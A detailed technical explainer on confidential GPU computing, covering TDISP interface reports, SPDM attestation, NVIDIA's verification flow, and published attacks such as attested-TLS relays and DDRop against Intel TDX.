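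According to the same thread, an AMD host, by contrast, can withdraw a mapping at any time, and the IOMMU reports any access that breaks the rules. The developer on the Intel side asked whether the host or the guest sees that report first, because a host that saw it first could suppress it. The objection is reasonable, and a guest that needs correct results shouldn't depend on the answer. It could compare the buffer with a checksum read from one of the GPU's protected registers, but TDISP doesn't require a device to provide such a checksum.

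### A GPU reset during inference

In one example, a GPU has two virtual functions, each running a language model for a different confidential guest. The hypervisor resets the first guest's function while its model is halfway through an answer.

On a Linux host, VFIO's normal reset procedure first removes the mappings to the function's registers, which conflicts with the TDX module's rules if the interface is still running. The developers' safer order is to release the interface from TDISP, remove the mappings and then reset the function. A hostile hypervisor can skip all of that and send the reset directly to the device. Events then unfold as follows:

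1. The GPU moves the first guest's interface from RUN to ERROR. It stops the interface's DMA and rejects further access to its protected registers.
2. The encrypted stream stays secure and the SPDM session stays open, because the reset affected only a virtual function. The second guest's job continues.
3. The first guest's weights, prompt and KV cache may still be in GPU memory. The GPU must keep them inaccessible to everyone, including the hypervisor.
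4. The guest's driver submits more work, and the GPU discards it. The driver then reads a protected status register, gets all ones and sends a state query. The GPU answers that the interface is in ERROR.
5. The guest throws away the unfinished answer. It detaches its driver and asks for the interface to be unlocked.
6. The host security manager sends STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST. The GPU scrubs the guest's data and moves the interface to CONFIG_UNLOCKED.
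7. The GPU locks the interface again and issues a new nonce. The guest repeats its checks and approves the start.
8. The driver loads the model into GPU memory again and restarts the request from the beginning.

The driver has to be detached in step 5 because of how Linux implements the procedure. In the guest-side code from Williams, in *[PATCH 5/7] PCI/TSM*, requests to lock, accept or unlock an interface fail while a driver is using it. Accepting an interface is safe only when no DMA mappings are active, and detaching the driver is a crude way to ensure this. *[RFC PATCH v4 00/11] coco/TSM*, a patch series for guests on Arm processors, also removes the interface's register mappings when the guest unlocks it.

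The host can't restore the interface by itself. It can redo only the first of three steps, locking the interface, and the guest still has to verify the device and accept it. For this reason, the developer in the VFIO discussion decided against having the host lock the interface again automatically.

#### When the stream or the session fails too

If the hypervisor had reset the physical function instead, both guests would have lost their interfaces, and the device would have destroyed the link keys. Before either guest could restart, the host would have had to stop the affected interfaces, disable the encrypted stream and set it up again with new keys. This recovery works with selective IDE as long as the host's configuration requests don't travel on the failed stream, and TDX Connect keeps them off it. With link IDE, which encrypts the traffic between two neighbouring ports, the device has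 to reject all packets after a failed check, and only a reset from the port above it restores communication.

A conventional reset would also have ended the SPDM session. Recovery would then start at an earlier step, with a new session between the host security manager and the device, then new link keys and new locks.

#### Late replies and reused tags

The GPU may have been waiting for data from the guest's memory when the reset occurred. Each DMA read carries a numeric tag, which the reply repeats so that the device can match the two. If the GPU clears its record of unanswered reads along with the interface's state, it may reuse one of their tags for a new read after the restart.

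Suppose the GPU requested part of the old prompt with tag 5 and the reply is late. After the restart, the GPU uses tag 5 to request a piece of the model's weights. If the old reply then arrives, the GPU could load prompt text as weights. Encryption may not prevent this, because resetting a virtual function leaves the stream and its keys in place, and the late reply is a genuine packet from the host.

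The device must therefore remember its outstanding tags even while it erases everything else. Intel says the device can avoid reusing those tags after it leaves ERROR, stay in ERROR until each missing reply has arrived or timed out, or perform a further function-level or conventional reset.

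## What does the device interface report say?

The device interface report is the device's own description of the settings it has locked for an interface. It lists the interface's memory ranges and the PCIe features the interface may use, and it can include extra data in a vendor-defined format. The guest has to learn these settings each time the device locks the interface, including after an error.

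The report describes locked settings, so the earliest time to fetch it is right after the interface is locked. On Intel's platform, the command that locks the interface also returns the report. The report is still accurate in RUN because the same settings stay locked. Once the interface returns to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, the guest can no longer rely on the old report and needs a new one after the next lock.

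### How the report reaches the guest

The device security manager writes the report, and the untrusted hypervisor delivers it. Intel's architecture specification of June 2025 describes how the guest can still be sure of what it receives:

1. The device sends the report to the TDX module through the encrypted SPDM session.
2. The module decrypts the report, calculates its SHA-384 digest (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the report changes) and stores the digest.
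3. The module gives the decrypted report to the hypervisor, which passes it to the guest.
4. The guest calculates the digest of the report it received and submits the result to the module.
5. The module compares the two digests.

The hypervisor could most easily tamper with the report in step 3, when it holds the report in readable form. For instance, it could change the flag for firmware updates so that a risky setting looks safe. The guest's digest would then differ from the module's, and the comparison would fail. Intel's specification calls the guest's command for this comparison TDG.TDI.VALIDATE in some passages and TDG.TDI.ACCEPT in others. A draft of the module's programming interface from Intel (2025) lists only TDG.TDI.VALIDATE.

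The hypervisor can use the readable copy to look up the sizes of the memory ranges and choose suitable page sizes for mapping them. The report contains none of the guest's secrets, so only its integrity needs protection.

A report can be up to 64 KiB long, according to the same draft, but the buffer for a single message to or from the device is one 4 KiB page. A long report therefore arrives in several pieces, which the module must assemble before the guest can check the whole report.

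### The fields

The table follows the list of fields in Intel's February 2023 device guide. The last column gives the value that Intel's host security manager requires in each field, or "Ignored" if the manager accepts any value.

| Field | What it describes | Intel's rule (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Interface flags, bit 0 | Whether the device refuses firmware updates while the interface is locked or running | Ignored |
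| Interface flags, bit 1 | Whether the interface sends DMA requests without a PASID, a number that selects one of several address spaces | Must be 1 |
| Interface flags, bit 2 | Whether the interface sends DMA requests with a PASID | Must be 0 |
| Interface flags, bit 3 | Whether the Address Translation Service (ATS) is on, which lets the device fetch address translations and cache them | Must be 0 |
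| Interface flags, bit 4 | Whether the Page Request Service (PRS) is on, which lets the device ask the host for a missing memory page | Must be 0 |
| MSI-X message control | Settings of the interrupt table | Must be 0 |
| LNR control | Settings for lightweight notifications, which alert a device to changes in host memory | Must be 0 |
| TPH control | Settings for processing hints, which suggest where the host should cache the device's data | Must be 0 |
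| MMIO range count | Number of memory ranges in the list | Ignored |
| MMIO ranges | First page, number of 4 KiB pages and attributes of each range | Ignored |
| Device-specific information length | Size of the vendor's data | Ignored |
| Device-specific information | Data in the vendor's own format | Ignored |

The first flag, bit 0, is easy to misread because a 1 means that the device does *not* allow firmware updates. If the bit is 0, the host could replace the GPU's firmware after the guest has checked it, and the guest's evidence would then describe firmware that is no longer running.

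The two PASID flags describe how the interface identifies its DMA. A GPU that serves several programs might give each one a PASID so that the IOMMU can use separate translation tables for each. Without PASIDs, all of the interface's DMA uses the same tables.

ATS matters more for security, because a device that has obtained a translation can send requests that already contain physical addresses. The host must either rely on the device to use those addresses properly or add another check. Page requests are less directly dangerous, but they make the device depend on the hypervisor to supply memory at the right moment.

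The interrupt and hint fields are related because TDISP 1.0 requires the device to lock its interrupt table before a confidential guest can use processing hints. A platform that cannot lock the table therefore cannot use the hints either.

Each MMIO range has attributes in addition to its position and size. The most important one shows whether the device protects the range. Another is a range ID, a number that ties the range to a part of the device's address layout. The host assigns each block of addresses to the device through a PCIe register called a base address register (BAR). K.V's Linux code for Arm guests skips a range if its ID matches the number of the BAR whose block contains the interrupt table, because the guest has no secure interrupts and so no reason to treat the table as private.

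Intel's architecture specification also lists the function ID in the report's contents. This ID is the bus, device and function number that identifies the interface. The device guide's list of fields doesn't include it, so the ID may instead belong to the message that carries the report.

### What the host checks and what it leaves to the guest

Intel's rules concern what the platform can support. For example, its host security manager requires bit 3 to be 0 because the 2023 version of TDX Connect does not support ATS for any guest. It ignores the firmware flag, the memory ranges and the vendor's data, because their acceptable values depend on the guest or the device.

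Suppose that two GPUs have reports that differ only in their interface flags. The first has bits 0 and 1 set, so its flags have the value 1 + 2 = 3. The second has only bit 1 set, so its value is 2. Both pass Intel's check, so a guest that requires fixed firmware has to check bit 0 itself, accepting the first GPU and rejecting the second. A third GPU with ATS on would have a value of 10 or 11 and would fail Intel's check regardless of the guest's policy.

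Intel calls the guest the "policy maker" for memory ranges and its own security manager the "policy enforcer". The manager does not parse the list of ranges, so it cannot identify which registers the device protects. It passes the list to the guest, which must determine which ranges need private mappings. The manager then ensures that accesses through those mappings leave the processor as trusted packets.

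The June 2025 draft of the interface specification is consistent with the 2023 rules. It has no table of report checks, but it lists DMA without PASIDs as supported by the module, and ATS, page requests, trusted interrupts and DMA with PASIDs as unsupported. It does not mention lightweight notifications or processing hints, and neither is likely to have become available by then. PCIe 6.0 had already deprecated the notifications. The hints need a locked interrupt table, but the only lock option the draft supports is the ban on firmware updates.

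Intel could loosen the ATS rule for some hardware. Its 2025 architecture specification allows for ATS on devices integrated into the processor package, but Intel expects to restrict ATS on external devices, such as a GPU on a PCIe card, unless the host has a suitable access control for them. More changes may follow, because Intel's documentation page lists a revised device guide from May 2025 and a September 2026 draft interface for a "simplified" TDX Connect architecture. The table's last column gives the rules of the first version.

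### Comparing the report with the hypervisor's mapping

A guest normally learns the size and position of a device's registers from PCIe configuration space, which the hypervisor can virtualise. The hypervisor also chooses which physical page each guest address maps to. The report gives the guest the device's own description of its registers to compare with what the hypervisor has set up.

In this invented example, a GPU interface has a protected range of 16 MiB for its registers, which is 4,096 pages of 4 KiB. An unprotected range of 16 pages follows directly after it and contains performance counters. The lock request set an address-reporting offset of 10,000,000 pages, which the GPU adds to each starting position in the report. The positions here are page numbers instead of byte addresses to keep the figures short.

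| | Register range | Counter range |
|---|---|---|
| Real first page | 81,920,000 | 81,924,096 |
| First page in the report | 91,920,000 | 91,924,096 |
| Number of pages | 4,096 | 16 |
| Protected | Yes | No |

In both rows of page numbers, the counters begin 4,096 pages after the registers, so the guest can see that nothing lies between them.

The hypervisor places the register range at page 4,096,000 of the guest's private address space. If it has done so correctly, the guest's first page leads to the GPU's first register page, the second to the second, and so on. Number the pages from 0, and let *p(i)* be the real page behind the guest's page *i*, *k* the offset and *r* the first page in the report. A correct mapping satisfies

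*p(i) + k = r + i*

for every *i* from 0 to 4,095. For page 10, the real page should be 81,920,010. Adding the offset gives 91,920,010, which is also the report's first page plus 10.

The guest cannot compute this sum alone because it has no access to *p(i)*. The host security manager can, because it controls the private mappings and composes the lock request that contains the offset. On Intel's platform, the guest takes the ranges from the report and requests that the module accept the mappings. The module then verifies that the pages are the right ones and belong to that guest's interface. AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) defines the guest message MMIO Validate for the equivalent step.

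#### Two swapped pages

Suppose page 10 contains the doorbell register and page 11 contains a register that clears the GPU's work queue. The hypervisor swaps the two pages. The guest's page 10 now maps to real page 81,920,011, and adding the offset gives 91,920,011 instead of 91,920,010, so the check fails and the guest refuses the mapping.

The GPU could not have detected this swap. When the driver tried to ring the doorbell, its write would meet all five of the GPU's conditions for protected MMIO, so the GPU would clear its queue.

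#### A page from another device

The hypervisor could also map the guest's page 10 to another GPU's registers. If those registers were at real page 90,112,010, the sum would be 100,112,010, which is past the end of the reported range, 91,924,095.

The TDX module has a second defence, a table that records which interface owns each MMIO page and ensures that a page has only one owner at a time. But the hypervisor requests the entries in this table, so good evidence that a page belongs to the GPU has to come from the report instead.

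#### A partial mapping

Now suppose the hypervisor maps only the first 4,000 register pages and leaves out the last 96, or 384 KiB. Every mapped page passes the check. The guest finds the gap only because it works through all 4,096 pages in the report and has nothing to accept at page 4,000, counting from zero.

A guest that took the size from the virtualised configuration space might stop too early, at 4,000 pages. Its driver might later access a register outside those pages through shared memory, where the hypervisor could answer in the GPU's place. The module probably can't prevent this by itself, because it ignores the report's list of ranges and so has no record of how many pages there should be.

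#### The unprotected range

The guest can leave the counter range in shared memory because the GPU doesn't protect it. But if the guest accepted a shared mapping for the protected registers, the hypervisor could redirect the driver's writes to ordinary host memory and read them. To prevent this, the guest requires a private mapping for every range the report marks as protected. On Intel's platform, those ranges must also lie above 4 GiB in the physical address space. The example's registers meet this requirement because they start at 312.5 GiB.

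#### Page sizes

The TDX module can also map MMIO in 2 MiB blocks, so the host could cover the register range with eight mappings instead of 4,096.

The report counts in units of 4 KiB, even if the guest's operating system uses larger pages. Linux on Arm, for example, can run with 64 KiB pages, and a guest that multiplied the example's 4,096 by 64 KiB would calculate 256 MiB of registers instead of 16 MiB. K.V's code includes a "FIXME" note about the report's units.

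### What the report can't show

The fields in Intel's list don't include the device's maker, model or firmware version. Two GPUs with the same memory layout and settings could produce identical reports even if one had current firmware and the other had firmware with a known flaw. The guest needs the device's certificates and measurements to tell the two GPUs apart.

The report's accuracy also depends on the firmware that writes it. The digest shows that nobody changed the report after the TDX module received it, but compromised firmware can put false values in the report from the start. Some false values would do little harm because the host can block the behavior they hide. For example, if a GPU reported that ATS was off and then sent pre-translated requests, a host without ATS support should refuse them. The host has no comparable check on the firmware flag or on the mark that a range is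 protected. A GPU could report the expected values for both and then install new firmware, or let the hypervisor read the registers through some other path inside the device.

According to Intel's specification, the device signs its measurements with a private key that may belong to a small root of trust, while a larger and more exposed piece of firmware manages the SPDM session. That firmware could forge the measurements if only the session protected them. The interface report has no signature of its own, so only the session protects it inside the device. The guest therefore has to trust the session firmware for the report, even when it needs to trust only the root of trust for the measurements. A customer checking the GPU remotely must also rely on the guest to pass on the report and the result of the digest comparison.

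A report covers one interface. If a GPU has two virtual functions, the first guest's report doesn't describe the settings of the second guest's function.

The device-specific information is useful only to software that knows the vendor's format. A vendor could use it to describe settings that no standard field covers, such as how the GPU has divided its memory between functions. A general-purpose operating system can confirm that this data arrived unaltered, because the digest covers it, but only the vendor's driver or a verification service that understands the format can judge whether the settings are safe. Without either, the guest could compare the data with a copy from a GPU it already trusts, but it would have to decide how to handle each harmless difference.

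## How does the guest know the GPU and its firmware are genuine?

The interface report doesn't identify the GPU's maker or firmware, so the guest also needs evidence based on a secret key inside the chip. The vendor's certificates show that the key belongs to one of its products. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware, and the vendor's reference manifest lists the expected values. Collecting and checking this evidence is called attestation, and the program that checks it is called a verifier.

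### The device key and its certificates

NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host system never have access to this key. The GPU can sign data with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.

The public key alone doesn't reveal who made the chip, so the vendor signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to one of its devices. A further certificate covers the key that the vendor signed with, and the chain continues up to a root certificate, which the verifier already has from a source it trusts. The verifier then takes these steps:

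1. It reads the GPU's certificate chain through SPDM.
2. It compares the root at the top with its own copy.
3. It checks each signature from the root down to the GPU's own certificate.
4. It checks that the vendor hasn't revoked any certificate in the chain.
5. It chooses a new nonce and has the GPU sign it with the private key.

Certificates are public, so a counterfeit could present a chain copied from a genuine GPU and pass the first four steps. It would fail the last one because it lacks the private key. A recording of a genuine GPU's earlier answer would also fail, since it would contain an old nonce.

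When SPDM opens an encrypted session, the device signs a record of the exchange that includes the key material both sides have just generated. This ties the device's identity to the session. If a host imitates a GPU in software and forwards every SPDM message to a genuine GPU in another server, the signatures are valid, but only the host security manager and the genuine GPU can work out the session keys. The link keys are sent inside that session, so the imitation can relay the guest's data but can't decrypt it.

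Revocation is harder to enforce. Someone who extracts a GPU's key can impersonate that GPU until the vendor revokes its certificate, and the guest has to check for revocation over a network that the hypervisor may control. A strict guest rejects the GPU if it gets no answer. The hypervisor can then deny the guest a GPU by blocking the check, but it could already deny the guest a GPU in other ways.

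### Signed measurements

A genuine GPU can still run the wrong firmware. As the GPU starts, a small root of trust hashes the firmware before running it. The GPU returns the results over SPDM as a numbered list. Besides hashes of firmware and configuration, the list can include the firmware's version, its security version and whether debugging is on. A vendor normally raises the security version only when a release fixes a serious flaw, so several ordinary releases may share the same one.

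The device signs its list of measurements together with the requester's nonce. Suppose a host records a GPU's signed measurements in March, when the firmware is up to date, and installs an older, vulnerable release in April. If a verifier asks for measurements in May, the March recording will contain the wrong nonce, and a newly signed list would reveal the older firmware.

If a small root of trust both takes and signs the measurements, faulty firmware that starts later can't change them. But the measurements describe the firmware only as it was loaded, so an attacker might exploit a bug to take over the running firmware without changing any hash.

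### Reference manifests and policy

The verifier needs reference values to compare the hashes with, so the vendor publishes a signed reference manifest (RIM) for its firmware. The verifier checks the manifest's signature, then compares the manifest with the device's list of hashes.

A white paper for software developers (Intel, 2022) gives an example of a guest's policy, in which the device's certificate must lead to a trusted root and its measurements must match the vendor's latest manifest. The manifest must be the latest because an old one still has a valid signature. A hypervisor could install last year's vulnerable firmware and supply the matching manifest. The guest therefore needs another way to rule out old releases, such as an online service or a minimum security version.

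Policies differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the vendor. Suppose a vendor fixed a serious flaw in release 12 of its GPU firmware and raised the security version from 4 to 5. One customer accepts only the hash of release 13, and another accepts any firmware with a security version of at least 5.

| Firmware on the GPU | Security version | Exact hash of release 13 | Minimum version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
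| Release 11, with the flaw | 4 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Release 12 | 5 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Release 13 | 5 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Release 14, issued yesterday | 5 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Release 13, altered by an attacker | 5 | Rejected | Accepted, if the GPU runs it |

As the last row shows, requiring a minimum version is safe only if the GPU refuses to run firmware without the vendor's signature, because an attacker can alter a release without changing its version number. Exact hashes don't depend on that refusal, and they let a customer insist on a release that somebody has examined. But they also cause outages after routine updates. If a cloud provider installs release 14 overnight, the first customer's guests will reject every GPU in the morning.

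A compromise is to accept any release that appears in a vendor-signed manifest and has a security version of at least 5. This policy rejects the altered release 13 and accepts release 14 without anyone editing a list, but the customer still has to trust future releases the vendor signs.

### Evidence at second hand

With TDISP, the host security manager, not the guest, holds the SPDM session with the GPU, and the hypervisor delivers the evidence to the guest. The guest therefore has to verify that the evidence is unaltered and that it belongs to the right device.

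In Intel's 2022 design, the TDX Provision Agent, a small confidential VM that extends the TDX module, opens the session. It collects the device's certificates and measurements, returns them to the hypervisor for later use, and gives the TDX module the session keys and a hash of the device information. The guest later has the module check the guest's copy of this information against the hash, as it does for the interface report.

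The device's signature prevents the hypervisor from altering the measurements, and this comparison detects when the hypervisor substitutes evidence from another genuine device. Suppose a server has two genuine GPUs, A with current firmware and B with a vulnerable release. The hypervisor attaches B to the guest but hands over A's certificates and measurements. Every signature is valid, and A's firmware matches the latest manifest. The comparison still fails, because the module's record for B's session contains the hash of B's evidence.

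Intel reduces the guest's decision to four questions:

- Are the device's identity and measurements acceptable?
- Does a secure session exist between the host security manager and the device, and is the identity behind it the same one the guest received?
- Did the TDX module set all the keys for the encrypted link?
- Has the hypervisor configured and mapped the interface as expected?

The guest answers the first question with its own policy and the last with the interface report. It relies on the module for the other two because it can't observe the session or the link keys. The guest already depends on the module to protect its memory, so this requires less additional trust than it seems to.

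The evidence may also be outdated by the time the guest checks it. The agent collects it once per device, when the session opens, and in Intel's sequence that happens before the hypervisor has assigned the interface to a guest. The agent also chose any nonce in the signed answer, so the guest can't use the nonce to judge the answer's age. Many events that would make the evidence outdated, such as a full reset, also end the session. A firmware update might not if the session is allowed to survive it, so the guest has another reason to check the report's flag for firmware updates.

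Intel notes that the guest must also verify the GPU's driver before using the interface, unless the attestation of the guest's operating system already covers the driver.

### Arm's digests

Arm's design leaves more of the checking to the guest than Intel's does. A confidential VM on Arm is called a realm, and a trusted component called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) plays a role similar to that of Intel's TDX module. In the *coco/TSM* Linux patches (K.V, 2026), the host keeps copies of the evidence. The guest fetches these copies, asks the RMM for digests of what the device actually sent, and checks the copies against the digests. On Intel, the guest submits a hash and the TDX module makes the comparison.

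The patches check four objects:

- the device's certificates
- its measurements
- the interface report
- the record of the SPDM negotiation, in which the two sides agreed on a version, capabilities and algorithms

A host might try to steer the two sides towards a weaker algorithm. A verified negotiation record lets the guest see which algorithms protect the session and refuse weak ones. The patches also let the guest request new measurements, which reduces the problem of old evidence.

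Matching digests show only that the host delivered the evidence intact. GPU B from the earlier example, which has vulnerable firmware, would pass this check if the host relayed its evidence unchanged. Software in the guest still has to compare the measurements with a manifest and decide whether to accept the GPU. It can do this between the patches' separate lock and accept steps. The kernel turns on the device's DMA only after attestation succeeds.

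### NVIDIA's established flow

NVIDIA's customers could check a GPU before TDISP was available. With a bounce buffer, the guest and the GPU need shared keys, so NVIDIA's driver inside the guest opens its own SPDM session with the GPU. The hypervisor relays the messages, and the CPU's security manager is not involved.

The guest generates a nonce, and the GPU returns its certificate chain and a signed report of its measurements. A verifier checks the chain, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's manifests for the GPU's firmware and driver. The guest can run the verifier locally or send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). The verifier produces a signed token, a short text document that contains its findings and that other software can check. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for a single Blackwell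 GPU as the same as for the older Hopper generation, including the programming interface and token structure.

A local verifier lets the customer set the policy and inspect the code that applies it, but someone has to keep its manifests current. The remote service does that work, though it has to be reachable, and NVIDIA learns when customers start their GPUs. Using it doesn't add a new company to the trusted computing base, since the customer already relies on NVIDIA for the key, the firmware and the manifests.

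This flow lets the guest check the GPU more directly than TDISP does. The guest chooses the nonce, so it knows the answer is new. The GPU at the other end of the session is the one that will decrypt the guest's data, so no trusted intermediary is needed to connect the evidence to the device. TDISP is less direct because the processor's hardware, not the guest's driver, has to hold the link keys.

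### How a remote user learns the result

The guest has now verified the GPU, but the developer who owns the model is usually elsewhere and also needs to know that the guest is running the right software and has a genuine GPU. The model is therefore usually encrypted, and the decryption key is released only after evidence from both the CPU and the GPU has been checked.

According to NVIDIA, its remote service verifies a bundle of the GPU's report and measurements from AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, and the customer can then send secrets such as model keys to the guest. NVIDIA can publish reference values for its own firmware but not for a guest image that the customer built, so the customer still has to supply that image's expected launch measurement.

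The two pieces of evidence have to be connected, or an operator could pair a good CPU report from one machine with a good GPU report from another. TDX and SEV-SNP both let the guest put 64 bytes of its own data into the CPU's signed report, and a key server can use this field as follows:

1. The key server sends the guest a nonce, *n*.
2. The guest generates a key pair with public key *P* and collects the GPU's evidence, *G*.
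3. The guest calculates *R* = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *P* ‖ *G*), where ‖ joins the values end to end. SHA-512 produces 512 bits, which fill the 64 bytes exactly.
4. The CPU signs a report that contains *R* and the guest's launch measurement.
5. The key server checks both sets of evidence and recalculates *R*.
6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model key with *P* and sends it to the guest.

If the hypervisor replaced *P* with its own key or exchanged *G* for another GPU's evidence, *R* would no longer match. But the CPU doesn't check what *R* represents. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that SEV-SNP firmware copies the field containing *R* into the report without interpreting it. The key server can verify that the guest's software put *G* there, but has to infer from the launch measurement that this software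 correctly identifies the GPU it uses.

The launch measurement can't cover the GPU directly, because the guest accepts the GPU after the guest has started. TDX has additional registers where a guest can record later events. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that SEV-SNP has no equivalent, so on AMD the guest has to use the 64 bytes of its own data that it can put in the attestation report.

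NVIDIA says the check typically runs once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. A user who connects a week later therefore depends on the guest to detect whether the GPU has since entered the ERROR state and, if it has, to repeat the checks before using it again.

### Diversion and relay attacks

The remote user also needs to be connected to the guest that produced the evidence. Secure web connections use TLS, a protocol in which a server normally proves its name with a certificate. *Attested TLS* adds evidence from a confidential VM, but researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found in 2026 that several versions of it can leave a user connected to the wrong machine.

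*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. In both, the server sends attestation evidence instead of its ordinary certificate. The client learns that it has reached genuine hardware running the expected software, but not whose hardware it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to a different server that also passes attestation, possibly one in the attacker's own building, where the attacker can tamper with it.

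Restoring the server's name doesn't prevent a relay attack, in which the client accepts evidence from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues tested seven ways to tie evidence to a connection during setup and proved that none of them prevents a relay. Their attack doesn't require physical access to the server, but it does require the temporary private key that the guest uses for TLS, which could be exposed by a leak or poor random numbers. The researchers recommend attesting after the connection is set up, when the evidence can include a secret that only its two ends share.

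Most of the affected suppliers have responded. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and its post *TLS and TEEs* explains the problem in its own product. The draft standard was withdrawn in July. In September, Privasys moved to performing attestation after the handshake. Edgeless Systems published two advisories for its product Contrast, but in September Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

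Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software, accepts the finding but objects to headlines about a broken trust mechanism. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That seems right for the GPU. The user is connected to the wrong guest, but every TDISP check still works on both the intended server and the attacker's, so each guest has correctly verified the GPU attached to it.

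The exchange between the CPU and the GPU avoids the relay problem because the device's signature covers the key material for the session. It does resemble diversion in one respect, because a guest normally accepts any genuine GPU that satisfies its policy, so the hypervisor can choose which one the guest gets. A customer who fears tampering with particular cards could accept only certificates from a list of known GPUs, but would have to update the list whenever the provider replaces a card.

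### DDRop

All of these checks assume that the CPU's own evidence is true. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how an attacker with brief physical access could falsify that evidence on Intel TDX. The attacker inserts a small circuit board, whose parts cost $159, between the processor and a memory module. After that, an attacker who controls the host can run the attack entirely from software.

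The board makes selected writes to memory disappear. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory but don't check that it contains the most recent data, so the processor reads the old contents and decrypts them without noticing anything wrong. On TDX, the researchers used this to gain access to memory that should have been out of reach, with two main results:

- **Forged evidence.** They ran a confidential VM of their own and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. The TDX module then issued a valid report with the false measurement.
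- **Exposed memory.** They switched another customer's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the original state so that the victim kept running unaware. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success.

DDRop exposed a victim's memory only in logical integrity mode, TDX's default for protecting memory, but it can forge the measurement in the stronger cryptographic mode too. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop also interferes with confidential VMs on AMD, but the researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel.

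#### The vendors' position

The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies had set out their policy on physical attacks a year earlier, after TEE.fail, an attack that read encrypted data from the same type of memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope. The same reasoning would exclude DDRop, which also needs a board on the memory bus.

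That position is consistent with the published threat models, but it's awkward for customers who bought confidential computing so that they wouldn't have to trust the data centre. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI concludes that the technology isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. The agency advises customers worried about such attacks to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they can't trust.

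Physical access isn't always necessary for an attack. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP in which a malicious hypervisor misdirects the AMD Secure Processor's memory traffic while the processor sets up SEV-SNP's protections. The hypervisor can then read guests' memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Secure Processor is also AMD's host security manager, so a guest that accepts a GPU depends on it too.

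#### Which TDISP checks would still hold

Neither TDX result involved a TDISP device, so the effect on TDISP has to be inferred from where each check takes place.

| Check | Where it takes place | After DDRop on TDX |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's certificates and signed measurements | A verifier outside the server | Holds |
| The same evidence | A guest that the attacker has put into debug mode | The attacker may be able to change the verdict |
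| Locked configuration, start nonce and packet rules | The GPU | Holds, as long as the session and link keys stay secret |
| Hash of the evidence and ownership of register pages | The TDX module | Uncertain, because its records may be in server memory |
| Guest's launch measurement | The CPU's signed report | Fails |

The GPU's private key is never in the server's memory, so DDRop can't make a counterfeit GPU pass as genuine. An attacker can instead attach a real GPU with current firmware to a rogue guest with a forged launch measurement, and the GPU will pass every TDISP check. The evidence from both the CPU and the GPU then passes verification, so the key server sends the model key to the attacker.

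TEE.fail had reached a similar conclusion about NVIDIA's established flow. The researchers told SecurityWeek that confidential VMs are the trust anchor for NVIDIA's GPU protection, so their attack on the CPU also breaks GPU attestation.

Intel's Provision Agent might be another weak point, because it is also a confidential VM and handles the SPDM session keys. If an attacker could switch the agent into debug mode and copy those keys, the GPU could no longer distinguish the TDX module's commands from the attacker's. This is speculation, and it applies to the 2022 design in the default memory mode.

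Rezabek and colleagues propose a partial remedy for attacks of this type. Their system links the CPU's evidence to a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, so a remote user can check that the guest is running in that provider's data centre. They built it on TDX servers in Google Cloud. It wouldn't detect a DDRop board, and it assumes that the provider keeps attackers away from the hardware.

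## How does the guest accept the GPU, step by step?

The host first opens a secure session with the GPU and encrypts the link, usually before the customer's guest exists. The guest later has the GPU's interface locked, checks the evidence, accepts the memory mappings and has the interface started. It then loads the GPU's driver, which sets up the first DMA to private memory.

In this example, a Linux server has an Intel processor and one GPU, and a single guest will receive the entire GPU. Linux had merged only part of the necessary code by mid-2026, so the steps combine Intel's published design with guest controls that kernel developers have proposed.

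### Step 1: The host connects to the GPU

When the server boots, the host's kernel finds the GPU and the host security manager. Host software then writes the manager's name to `connect`, one of the files through which Linux exposes a device's settings. In Williams's kernel code, this write opens the SPDM session and can also set up link encryption.

To encrypt the link, the kernel reserves a block of registers at each end and enters the requester IDs and memory addresses that the encrypted stream covers, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Trusted Execution Environment Security Manager (TSM)*. The host security manager supplies the keys. If the stream doesn't become secure when the kernel switches it on, the kernel gets an error. If the stream becomes insecure later, Linux treats it like a link that has gone down.

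The host security manager checks the GPU's signature on the new session. A hostile hypervisor could block the messages, but that would only make the GPU unusable. It could also connect a counterfeit GPU, but the guest would find out when it checked the certificates. If the hypervisor entered the wrong addresses for the stream, some traffic would travel outside the stream, and the GPU would reject any of it sent to its protected registers.

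Linux usually represents the security manager as a hardware device, such as the AMD Secure Processor. The TDX module is software with no hardware device of its own, so the Intel patches under review in *coco/tdx-host* (Tng, 2026) add a stand-in called `tdx_host`.

### Step 2: The guest boots with an ordinary GPU

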